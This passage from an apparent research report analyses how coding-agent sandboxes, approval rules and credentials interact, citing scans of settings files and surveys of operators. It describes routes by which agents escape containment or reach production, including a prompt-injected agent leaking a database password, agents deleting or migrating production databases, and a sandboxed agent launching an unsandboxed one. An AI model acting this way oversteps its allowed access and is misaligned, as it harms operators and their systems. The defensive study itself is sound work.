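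Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, listed fifteen ways an agent could read protected files in a physics program and worked out which of them permission rules and a sandbox covered in one real setup. Both controls covered two, the sandbox alone covered seven, and permission rules alone covered one. Neither covered the remaining five, which included reads by a connector and by a hook. Roy derived most of this from the vendor's documentation and the setup's own rules, and tried only two of the routes. The counts would differ in other setups, but they support the general finding that the two controls cover different operations and that some operations fall under neither.

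Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended runs and recommends a boundary around the whole agent. That wider boundary keeps a local connector away from the rest of the disk. It can do little to restrict the connector's main function, though, because the connector can't work without its token and a route to its service.

### Where the credentials are

A sandboxed command can get credentials from environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. Commands that Codex runs inherit these variables from the operator's shell (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*). On developers' machines, the variables routinely include access keys and database addresses with passwords. Claude Code's sandbox removes only the variables that the operator has listed. If the shell has already loaded a password into a variable, blocking the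 file it came from doesn't help.

Logged-in command-line tools are easy to overlook because the operator doesn't have to enter a password each time. The GitHub tool `gh`, for example, stores a login and uses it for every later command, so an agent that can run the tool can act as the operator. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes internal rules that let Codex view GitHub pull requests and inspect Kubernetes clusters (groups of servers that run an organisation's software) outside the sandbox, without approval. Limiting this exception to lookups seems a sensible compromise. But the rules restrict which commands run automatically, and the login those commands use may permit much more than lookups.

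A container starts with none of the operator's files, but mounting a folder from the host machine makes it available inside the container. If the operator mounts only the project, the keys in the home folder stay outside. Mounting the whole home folder is convenient because it includes shell settings and Git's configuration, but it also gives the agent access to the SSH keys, the cloud login and the stored session of every command-line tool.

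OpenAI's warning about malicious projects in development containers applies to all of these. The company advises giving Codex full access in these containers only with trusted repositories, and monitoring what it does. This advice addresses theft, so it wouldn't have helped in the migration example, where the repository was trustworthy and the agent made a mistake.

In OpenAI's cloud product, Codex first runs a setup phase that installs the project's dependencies, with access to the network and to any secrets the operator has configured. It then deletes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without internet access. However, environment variables last for the whole task, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, so a database password entered as a variable instead of a secret remains available to the agent. A setup script that copies a secret into a settings file might also leave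 it available, because deleting the secret doesn't delete the copy.

GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables* explains how operators can give Copilot's cloud agent credentials so that it can download private packages or use connectors. Operators therefore can't tell much about which credentials the agent has just from knowing that it runs in the vendor's cloud. A firewall limits the agent's internet access by default, but GitHub always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to work with GitHub itself.

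### Local confinement and remote authority

A sandbox confines a process on one computer, whereas a credential gives its holder authority on another computer, where the sandbox has no force. Suppose an agent has a cloud login and decides, for whatever reason, to delete a database:

1. A command reads the login from a file or an environment variable. The sandbox can prevent this if it has a rule against reading that file or passing on that variable.
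2. The command sends a deletion request to the cloud provider. The sandbox can prevent this if the provider's host isn't on the allowed list.
3. The provider checks the login, which belongs to somebody with permission to delete databases. The request looks the same as one the operator had typed, and the provider has no way to check it against the settings on the laptop.
4. The provider deletes the database on its own servers. No file on the laptop changes, so the sandbox's limit on writing never applies.

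The sandbox can intervene only at the first two steps. After that, the result depends on what the provider allows that login to do. A read-only login would fail at the third step with or without a sandbox. A sandbox may therefore stop an agent from deleting a holiday photo in the home folder but let it delete the company's customer records, because only the photo is on the laptop.

A stolen credential is worse, since the thief can use it from any computer the service accepts. Closing the session or destroying the container doesn't cancel it. Somebody has to find out that it leaked and then revoke it at the service that issued it.

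With a connector, the agent doesn't need to read the token. It asks for an action, and the connector attaches the token. This is safer in one respect, because the agent can't leak a token it can't read. Anthropic's *Secure deployment* recommends keeping credentials outside the agent's boundary for high-security uses. But if the connector passes on every request, the agent can still do everything the token permits.

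In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the operator's GitHub token stays outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a narrower credential for the repository. Before forwarding a push, which uploads changes to GitHub, Anthropic's proxy also checks that it goes only to the branch the session is meant to change. The agent could still upload bad code to that branch, but it couldn't overwrite the main branch this way.

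### One laptop under four kinds of isolation

Consider a developer whose laptop has four ways to reach other systems:

- **A source-hosting token**, stored in the home folder by a command-line tool. It can change or delete any of the team's repositories.
- **A cloud login**, also in the home folder, with permission to create and delete servers and databases.
- **The production database's address and password**, in a settings file in the project folder. Git ignores the file, so it isn't in the shared repository.
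- **A connector for the team's issue tracker**, which runs on the laptop and has its own token.

The table's two sandbox columns cover Claude Code's shell sandbox on a Mac or Linux, with no commands allowed to run outside it. In the container column, the whole agent runs inside the container and has ordinary internet access. The cloud container starts with a fresh copy of the repository and no credentials added by the developer. "Usable" means that the agent can act on the remote system.

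| Item | Project-only sandbox, no network | Sandbox with allowed domains | Container with home folder mounted | Vendor's cloud container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-hosting token | Readable, not usable | Usable if the host is on the list | Usable | Absent; the vendor may supply narrower access to the repository |
| Cloud login | Readable, not usable | Usable if the provider is on the list | Usable | Absent |
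| Production database password | Readable, not usable | Readable; most database programs can't connect | Usable if the laptop can reach the database | Absent |
| Issue-tracker connector | Usable | Usable | Usable if it runs in the container | Absent unless set up there |

The sandbox with no network protects the remote systems behind three of the four items but doesn't restrict the connector. The agent can still read the three credentials and send them out through the connector. An agent following a prompt injection could paste the database password into a ticket, where everyone with access to the tracker could read it. The injection might well come from the tracker itself, since tickets often contain text from outsiders.

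With an allowed-domain list, allowing a domain for one purpose can expose other resources. Claude Code's proxy stops most database programs from connecting to the production database. But if the developer has allowed the cloud provider's domain so that the agent can read server logs, the agent can use the cloud login to delete the database through the provider. An operator who checks only the database password would miss this risk. In Codex with the network on and `network_proxy` off, the agent can connect to the database directly.

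The container with the home folder mounted gives the least protection of the four, although "in a container" probably sounds more isolated than "in a sandbox". It limits the damage an agent can do to the rest of the laptop. But the agent can still reach all four remote systems, and it can also delete the home folder if the developer mounted it as writable.

The cloud container protects best because the laptop's credentials aren't in it, but a few settings can change that. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes options for network access and for environment variables that last through the session, and Codex's cloud product has similar ones. If the developer adds the database password as a variable and opens the network so that the tests can run, the agent can reach production from the vendor's cloud much as it could from the laptop.

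## How common are permissive settings with credentials or production in reach?

Permissive approval settings are common. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and about half of active terminal users had created rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Published figures cover approvals fairly well, but they cover credentials only in part and sandboxes hardly at all. Nobody has published a count of how many of these operators also gave an agent access to production credentials without isolating it from them.

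### Approvals saved in 18,470 settings files

When an operator tells Claude Code to stop asking about a command, it saves an allow rule in the project's `settings.local.json` file. Developers usually keep this file out of shared repositories, but the security vendor UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 such files from public GitHub repositories and counted the permissions in them.

| Rule in the file | What it lets the agent do without a prompt | Share of files |
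|---|---|---|
| Any `find` command | Search for files | 29.0% |
| Any `rm` command | Delete files and folders | 22.2% |
| Any `curl` command | Send and fetch data over the web | 21.3% |
| Any `git push` command | Upload code to a remote repository | 19.7% |
| Any `python` command | Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Any `node` command | Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| Any `bash` command | Run any shell command | 2.6% |

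Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule of any kind.

The Python rule is the most worrying of the common ones, because a Python program can also delete files, send data and push code. Operators can end up with such a rule without setting out to write one. According to UpGuard, Claude Code may offer to stop asking about a command regardless of its arguments, and if the operator accepts, the rule stays in the file. Under the `git push` rule, the agent uses the operator's own login, so it may be able to push to the operator's other repositories, including an employer's.

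These files record approvals, and UpGuard doesn't report whether a sandbox was running. Some of the files may partly indicate whether one was, but they wouldn't show a sandbox turned on in the user settings or a container around the agent. Even a running sandbox wouldn't make the broad rules harmless, because those rules can also approve retries outside the sandbox.

UpGuard's percentages are also shares of files, not people. UpGuard describes the 4,101 files with the deletion rule as 4,101 users, but a developer with ten projects could have contributed ten files. The 1.1% figure probably understates how many operators use deny rules, because a careful operator might well put them in the user settings, which UpGuard didn't collect. Developers who publish a file meant to stay private may not be typical, though it's hard to say whether that raises or lowers the percentages.

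### Two wider scans of public repositories

UpGuard considers the `find` rule dangerous because the program's `-exec` option runs other commands. According to Claude Code's documentation, however, a wildcard rule for `find` doesn't approve the forms that run other commands or delete files. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) first made the same assumption as UpGuard in their own scan for *Scanning the Harness*, and correcting it removed 62 of their findings. Under the rules that Anthropic documented in September 2026, UpGuard's most common risky rule therefore mostly permits searching.

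Kapner and colleagues, most of them at the software company Red Hat, scanned 3,171 public repositories. Of these, 2,660 were "setups", repositories that combine at least two kinds of agent configuration, such as hooks and connector declarations. They found settings that allow unrestricted shell access, or broad use of a program that can run arbitrary code, in 67 setups. That is 2.5% of all setups and 12.6% of the 533 that had hooks or settings files. Including setups with skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular task) that pre-approve broad use of tools brings the total to 165, or 6.2%.

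The rate is 2.5% or 12.6%, depending on which repositories go in the denominator. Both are low compared with UpGuard's figures, given that Kapner and colleagues counted many kinds of broad rule together and UpGuard found 14.5% for Python alone. The difference is probably due to the sample. Kapner and colleagues searched for repositories that advertise or distribute agent tooling, and people tidy up what they publish for others to use, while UpGuard found files left over from daily work. The Red Hat team also notes that it measured what the files declare, and that the permissions in force depend on the tool and how it is deployed.

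Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, found that under 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public repositories declared any permission boundary, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows, the files that define automated jobs on GitHub. The result rests on only 31 confirmed cases and a parser that Madatha calls fragile, and Madatha presents it as indicative only. Many of the files are also plain-language instructions for the model, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, and operators normally set permissions elsewhere. The study would miss a strict Codex profile in an operator's home folder, for example.

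Madatha's firmer finding is that people copy these files. About 10% were exact duplicates of a file in an independent repository, and in three-quarters of the matching pairs the two files came from different organisations. An operator may therefore be using a configuration that someone else wrote for a different machine.

### How approvals loosen in daily use

Vendors can observe sessions, which are better evidence of practice than published files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%.

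Claude Code still asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from people changing a default that didn't suit them. The most experienced group also used the tool unusually heavily. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February 2026 had averaged about five a day, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who uses the tool that much rather than from individuals changing their habits.

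Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving each step, which is plausible. Monitoring helps when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it helps much less with a command that deletes a database, which may finish before anyone has read it. Anthropic doesn't separate sessions run in a sandbox or container from the rest, so some of those automatic approvals may have been safe.

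According to Anthropic's August 2026 post, 49.5% of active terminal users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands as of June. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The post doesn't make clear what the 5% and 43% are percentages of. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote an allow rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about 24% of active users had a very broad one.

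Either figure is well above UpGuard's 14.5% for Python, partly because Anthropic counts operators and UpGuard counts files. An operator with a Python rule in one project out of ten counts fully in Anthropic's figure, but adds one file with the rule and up to nine without it to UpGuard's. Broad rules were also becoming more common, by about 5 percentage points every five weeks according to Anthropic.

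Two other numbers in the post are easy to misread:

- **62% of users** had either used `bypassPermissions` or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Somebody who once silenced the prompts for `npm test` counts the same as somebody who works all day with no prompts.
- **25% of interactive sessions** started in `bypassPermissions` mode. This is a share of sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions surely ran in an isolated environment, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

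Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing human approval with a reviewing model, so it had an interest in showing how loosely people approve actions. The figures also predate that change. In `auto` mode, now the default, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code execution and restores them when the operator switches to another mode.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. The paper gives no percentage, and OpenAI staff may take more risks than most users, or be better informed. Still, this remark bears more directly on the mistake than UpGuard's larger count does, because Codex has its sandbox on by default and these users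 had given the agent standing permission to run commands outside it. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, so a sandboxed agent could start a second agent with no sandbox and no prompts.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, noticed similar rules. Its forum announcement *Agent Sandboxing* mentions operators who allowed `zsh`, a shell that can run any command. Cursor decided to build a sandbox instead of a more detailed system of allow rules.

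### One published figure on sandbox use

Cursor also published the only direct figure on how much agent work runs in a sandbox. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland wrote in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (February 2026) that a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox. Cursor had introduced it over the previous three months, so the share may be quite different by now.

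Some of the other two-thirds of requests may have come from operators who approved each command, and others from agents inside a container that Cursor's count wouldn't include, so they weren't necessarily exposed. The engineers don't break these requests down by approval setting or say what credentials were available. Sandboxed requests aren't necessarily safe, since Cursor's agents can ask to leave the sandbox.

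Surveys haven't established how often agents run with permissive settings and access to credentials or production. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 63% of 1,100 developers and other professionals rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, but its published results don't cover sandboxes or containers. A respondent who does use autopilot could be working in a disposable virtual machine or on a laptop logged in to the company's cloud account.

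### Credentials that end up in the approvals themselves

Some published settings files contain credentials, although UpGuard assumed that developers published their files because the files held none. The AI security company Lakera monitored about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, and found a `settings.local.json` file in 428 of them. Of those files, 33 contained credentials, or about one in thirteen.

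Credentials get into published npm packages through ordinary use of Claude Code. For example, the agent may propose testing a web service with a `curl` command that contains an access token. If the operator chooses to always allow the command, Claude Code saves its exact text, including the token, to a file in the project folder. npm includes that file in the published package unless the developer has excluded it. In such files, Lakera found GitHub tokens, npm tokens that can publish packages, a plaintext npm username and password, and production tokens for outside services.

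This is the only count in which a stored approval and a credential appear together, but it doesn't show how often permissive settings occur with working credentials or production in reach. A stored approval may cover only one exact command, which is much narrower than a rule for all Python commands. Lakera doesn't report whether the tokens still worked, how many gave access to production, or whether the developers used a sandbox. The share of operators with credentials in the agent's reach is probably far higher than one in thirteen, because most credentials on a developer's machine are in places Lakera didn't look, such as environment variables and the home folder.

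Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) found live MCP connections in 50.8% of nearly 10,000 developer environments. Snyk is a security vendor, and the developers it scans may not be typical. A connection also doesn't imply access to production, since an MCP server may only look up documentation. Snyk also found that 37% of developers run three or more AI coding environments. Each has its own settings, so a count based on Claude Code or Codex alone can miss permissive settings in another tool.

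In *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), a survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners, 89% of teams using agents said the agents could write data, up from 52% a year earlier. The question covers agents of every kind, and the data could be a production database or a scratch file.

Agents' actual behaviour looks more reassuring. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its public API, about half of them in software engineering, and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. But this figure measures what agents did, and an agent can hold a production password for months without using it. An agent's access can also grow during a session. Claude Code asked for missing credentials or access in 12% of the cases where it stopped on its own. Some operators therefore start an agent without the keys it needs, which is good practice, and then have to decide mid-task whether to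 hand them over.

Even a company that builds coding agents can leave production within an agent's reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an internal case in which the agent attempted migrations against a production database, but gives no rate for such cases.

### Why two percentages don't give the overlap

None of these counts records approvals, isolation and credentials for the same operators.

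| Population | Approvals | Isolation | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings files on GitHub | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Agent setups on GitHub | Yes | No | Connector declarations only |
| Settings files in npm packages | Yes | No | Only those saved in the file |
| Claude Code users and sessions | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Codex users at OpenAI | Yes, without a percentage | Only rules for leaving the sandbox | No |
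| Cursor requests | Not reported | Yes | No |
| Developer environments scanned by Snyk | No | No | Connectors only |

If a share *a* of operators has permissive approvals, and a share *b* has credentials in the agent's reach with no effective isolation, the share with both lies between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*). Narrowing that range requires more information, so multiplying a share from one row by a share from another does not give a reliable estimate.

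Suppose that out of 100 operators, 60 have permissive approvals and 70 have exposed credentials. Only 40 have strict approvals, so at least 30 of the 70 with exposed credentials must also have permissive approvals. At most 60 operators can have both, which happens if everyone with permissive approvals also has exposed credentials.

The table gives this case and three more. All the numbers are illustrative, and none is an estimate.

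| Permissive approvals (*a*) | Exposed credentials (*b*) | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap | If the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 50% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 70% | 30% | 60% | 42% |
| 95% | 50% | 45% | 50% | 47.5% |

Multiplying gives the last column, which is correct only if approval settings and exposure are independent. They are almost certainly related, but no published figure shows whether this makes the true overlap larger or smaller. It would be larger if operators in a hurry tend to skip both the prompts and the work of setting up a container, and smaller if operators more often turn off the prompts because they have built a good container.

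UpGuard warns that an agent allowed to run `git add`, `git commit` and `git push` can change code and publish it without human review. Rules allowing these commands appear in 32.6%, 24.5% and 19.7% of the files, respectively. UpGuard could have counted the files that contain all three rules, but the separate percentages only show that the share is between zero and 19.7%. It is probably near the top of that range, since people tend to use the commands together.

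The published shares don't fit the formula as they stand, because *a* and *b* have to describe the same population. Anthropic's 25% is a share of Claude Code sessions and Snyk's 50.8% is a share of the developers it scanned, so these two figures alone can't give a share of operators.

The last row of the table matters because Claude Code's defaults have changed. If almost all operators have permissive approvals, the overlap must be close to *b*, and the approval setting hardly affects it. This may now be true of Claude Code's users, depending on whether `auto` mode, with its second model, counts as permissive. If it does, the number of operators who have left credentials exposed is a bigger concern than the number who have turned off their prompts.

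### The missing figure on belief

Even an exact count of the overlap would include operators who knowingly take a risk, like the Texas instructor. None of these datasets records whether an operator was relying on isolation.

Let *c* be the share of operators who count on isolation to keep their agent's work safe. The share who meet all three conditions then lies between max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2) and min(*a*, *b*, *c*). In the illustration with 60% and 70%, at least 30% of operators had both permissive approvals and exposed credentials. If 50% of operators count on isolation, between 0% and 50% are making the mistake. The minimum is zero because everyone with both permissive approvals and exposed credentials might be knowingly taking a risk. With these numbers, *c* would have to exceed 70% before we could be certain that anyone was making the mistake.

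Surveys of what operators believe could narrow this range, but only if they asked the same people about their settings and credentials. We can't safely assume that operators with permissive settings hold the same beliefs as operators in general. Heavy users who approve everything automatically may understand sandboxes better than beginners do, in which case many of them are knowingly taking the risk. Or months without an accident may have convinced them that something is protecting them.

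## What do operators believe about approvals and sandboxes?

Nobody has asked coding-agent operators what they think their sandbox covers and then checked whether they were right. Two surveys from autumn 2026 come closest. In one, most practitioners said they are more willing to grant an agent permission in an isolated environment. In the other, most developers said they often approve some kinds of actions without looking closely. These answers suggest that operators rely on isolation, which is sensible if the environment really is isolated, but the surveys don't measure how often operators are wrong to rely on it.

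### More permission for agents in isolation

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. The survey's permission questions went to the 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

Of those 107, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% said the same about access with clear limits. Three interviewees also pay less attention to requests in a controlled environment, and Salerno and colleagues write that these three rely on the sandbox around the agent. Only operators who rely on isolation in this way can confuse an approval policy with it, but these three may have been right to rely on it.

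The 82.2% figure isn't an estimate of how many operators count on isolation in their daily work. The researchers didn't inspect anyone's environment, so they couldn't tell whether it was isolated or what credentials it held. "Controlled" is also a broad word. Some interviewees trusted their agents because of safeguards their employer had set up, and a closely managed company laptop could be called controlled even if it has a login for the production database. The survey item is also about a tendency, and someone can be more willing to say yes in a container without ever having used one.

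When asked about reading files, nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, while 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. Many probably hold both views and see no conflict. But when Claude Code's sandbox is on with its usual auto-allow setting, commands can read most credential files without a prompt, so an operator who would refuse to let the agent read a cloud password may never be asked.

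In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what the agent does, 24.3% said partly and 0.9% said not at all. But almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Much of the gap may be because it is easier to tick "full" on a form than to explain an agent to a researcher.

An operator can understand an agent's output well and still not know what the agent could reach. For example, they can read every code change without knowing that the shell has loaded a cloud login. Another interviewee wanted a permanent display of active permissions, and 56.1% of survey respondents wanted finer control over permissions or resources.

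Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented. They also kept the survey short and didn't ask which tool each respondent used, so the results can't show which respondents were wrong to believe the sandbox is on by default. It is on by default in Codex but not in Claude Code.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

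*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. It asked how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside APIs or connected tools.

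Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That gap is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes, were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

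A careful code review can easily miss what an action did. In the migration example, the diff would show a corrected schema file, and a reviewer would be right to approve it. But the action also deleted a column from a database, which the diff doesn't cover.

Developers who knew of problems with agents tended to review approvals less closely. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none (odds ratio 3.02, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.38).

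Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds ratio fell only to 2.76. They don't claim that awareness causes careless approval, and such an effect would be odd. But the result makes it harder to blame quick approvals on ignorance of the dangers. Still, a developer who knows that agents sometimes delete databases can be wrong about whether the sandbox on their own laptop would prevent it.

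About half of the developers (53%) said they restricted the agent's access, and 38.4% worked on projects involving production systems. These figures come from the same people, so the overlap formula from the previous section applies to them:

- **Approval without close review, and no reported limit on access:** between 11% and 47% of the sample, or at least 22 developers.
- **Approval without close review, and work on production systems:** between about 2% and 38%, or at least five developers.
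- **All three together:** anywhere from none to 38%.

None of these ranges measures how often operators confuse approvals with sandboxing. Developers who work on a production system don't necessarily give the agent access to it, since they can fix the code on a laptop that has no login for the system. A developer who didn't report restricting access might still work in a container that somebody else set up.

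The survey provides no evidence that operators loosen approvals because they have arranged good isolation. If they did, developers who gave agents more autonomy should have reported more safeguards. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 development activities with the use of various safeguards and found no significant association in any of the 110 pairs. More autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons.

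This is discouraging because it suggests that permissive operators don't generally compensate with better protection. It isn't conclusive, because the data were self-reported and the sample of 203 could have been too small to detect a weak relationship.

Wu and colleagues used a self-selected sample, recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. They discarded about two-thirds of the social media and referral responses that had passed their first checks, because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast. They also didn't ask about allow rules, so a developer whose rules approve most commands in advance may have answered only about the few requests that still appear. Wu and colleagues call approval without close review a habit rather than a mistake, since it can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. It can also be reasonable in a container with nothing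 valuable in it.

### Feeling in control with less protection

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how much people's sense of control can differ from their actual protection. The experiment involved 113 people outside the software industry and no coding agents or sandboxes, so it is only indirect evidence about operators.

Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which seven went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

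| Arrangement | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Participant approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and passes on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participant sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People in the last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed every action. It was also lower than that of the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

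The rules themselves did little harm, since only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Even for private information, where "never" would not have blocked anything the task needed, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

Participants felt highly in control under all three arrangements. Those who had written rules saw fewer prompts and had less protection than those who approved everything, but they felt no less in control. An operator who has spent an afternoon on allow rules and network lists might feel similarly in control, whatever those rules and lists actually block.

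Yan can't say why the people with rules approved more. They may have felt the rules had already done some of the checking, but nobody tested that. Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later instead of assigning everyone at random.

### What a teacher sees students get wrong

The UT Austin course presents three common misunderstandings of agent permissions and has students choose one to defend before they see the evidence:

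- A rule against `rm -rf` means the agent can never delete the user's files.
- Prompts are what keeps the user safe, so an agent that asks more often is safer.
- The sandbox is on by default, so a newly installed agent is already confined to the project.

This is a teacher's observation, and the course gives no count of how many students believed any of these claims. It is still useful because someone who teaches the subject has probably heard them from real people. The belief about defaults matches the simpler form of the mistake almost word for word, but an operator could hold the `rm -rf` belief without having any opinion about sandboxes.

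### One label for two controls

Vendors sometimes present approvals and isolation as if they were a single setting. In its post about auto mode, Anthropic describes the sandbox and the flag that skips permissions as two solutions to approval fatigue. A chart in the post shows them alongside manual prompts, and its caption calls the options "permission modes", although the sandbox isn't one. A reader could reasonably expect from the chart that choosing a mode determines both approvals and isolation.

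Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) calls the arrangement in Claude Code a "human-in-the-loop sandbox". The name is accurate, because a person decides on exceptions to the sandbox. But it puts approvals and the sandbox in one phrase, so an operator who turns off approvals might assume that the sandbox still applies.

A separate study, *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), provides better evidence that people merge different controls. It reconstructs 30 episodes from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. People in these reports relied on enforced rules, written instructions, interface labels and the agent's past behaviour. When several of these appeared in the same session, people treated them as one boundary, even though some were much weaker than others.

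In 17 of the 30 episodes, the control existed and worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Only three episodes involved a control that failed although the person had understood it correctly. Yan chose well-documented cases and coded them alone, so 17 out of 30 doesn't show how common the problem is. Many of the 17 had nothing to do with sandboxes. For example, one person's safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with a particular tool.

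The same confusion can make operators expect too much freedom. Some users of the Codex desktop app had selected full access and told it never to ask for approval, but it still blocked deletions they had explicitly authorised. A hidden policy for each task was overriding the setting on the screen. These users lost time rather than data, but like an operator whose sandbox is missing, they couldn't see which control was in effect.

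### Many things called a sandbox

The word "sandbox" may mislead even an operator who distinguishes approvals from sandboxing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six coding tools and lists Docker, a container system, as the sandbox in Gemini CLI. For Codex and Cursor it lists Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which files a process can use. An agent in a container can see only the files somebody put there, while the Codex sandbox by default lets commands read almost the whole disk.

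"Sandbox" also has looser meanings. In OpenCode's source code it means a second working copy of a repository, and many online services use it for a test account. A developer who says "the agent only works in the sandbox" could mean a restricted process, a container, a separate branch of the code or a test account for a payment service. A colleague may assume the one with the strongest isolation.

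Researchers also use the word "sandbox" loosely. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's agent to an "over-broad sandbox configuration" that allowed writing to production. They use "sandbox" to mean whatever limits the agent has, so an agent can count as sandboxed even when it has access to production. Wu and colleagues group sandboxes with rollback and checkpoints as ways to make mistakes reversible. A sandbox can keep a mistake small, but it can't reverse one that has reached a remote system.

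Anthropic draws clearer distinctions among its own products. The Claude chat service runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code's sandbox runs on the user's machine. Claude Cowork, which is for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user selected, and the user's credentials stay outside it. Someone who uses all three could easily carry an expectation from one to another, for example by wrongly assuming that Claude Code's sandbox also keeps credentials out.

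It is easy to show that people use the word "sandbox" loosely, but much harder to show that this has led anyone to expose a production system. No survey has asked operators what they mean by the word. Loose usage would be among the easiest explanations to test, since a single open question would be enough.

### Are fewer prompts taken as a sign of safety?

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox with the promise of "drastically fewer permission prompts and increased safety". Both parts can be true, but an operator who mostly notices the drop in prompts might wrongly conclude that an agent that shows few prompts must be sandboxed.

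There is little evidence that people reason this way. Yan's experiment fits this loosely, since participants with fewer prompts felt as much in control as those with more. But UT Austin reports the opposite misunderstanding, that more prompts mean more safety, and one person Salerno and colleagues interviewed became suspicious when the prompts stopped. After this person refused several requests from Codex, it carried on working without asking, and the person concluded that it had found a way around the refusals.

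As the researchers point out, the agent may have found a permitted way to do the task, and Codex by default doesn't ask about commands that stay inside the sandbox. This interviewee took the lack of prompts as a sign that the agent had escaped, when it may have stayed inside the sandbox. People probably interpret a lack of prompts according to what they already believe about the agent. If so, fewer prompts would more often reinforce a belief that the agent is isolated than create one.

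### Tired of clicking

The evidence is strongest for fatigue. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts. Reading a prompt therefore seldom changes the outcome, but the figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because most requests from a competent agent should be approved.

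However, fatigue explains why operators loosen approvals, not why they would believe that the agent is isolated. A tired operator might turn off the prompts without believing that. Fatigue may still contribute to the false belief indirectly, because somebody who badly wants the prompts to stop has a motive to accept "it's sandboxed" without checking. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

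Repeated approval prompts can also weaken the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found 41 in which the sandbox blocked legitimate work, left too much open, or both. They conclude that repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox push people to disable it. An operator who disables it could well forget and go on thinking of the project as sandboxed.

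### Operators who know and accept the risk

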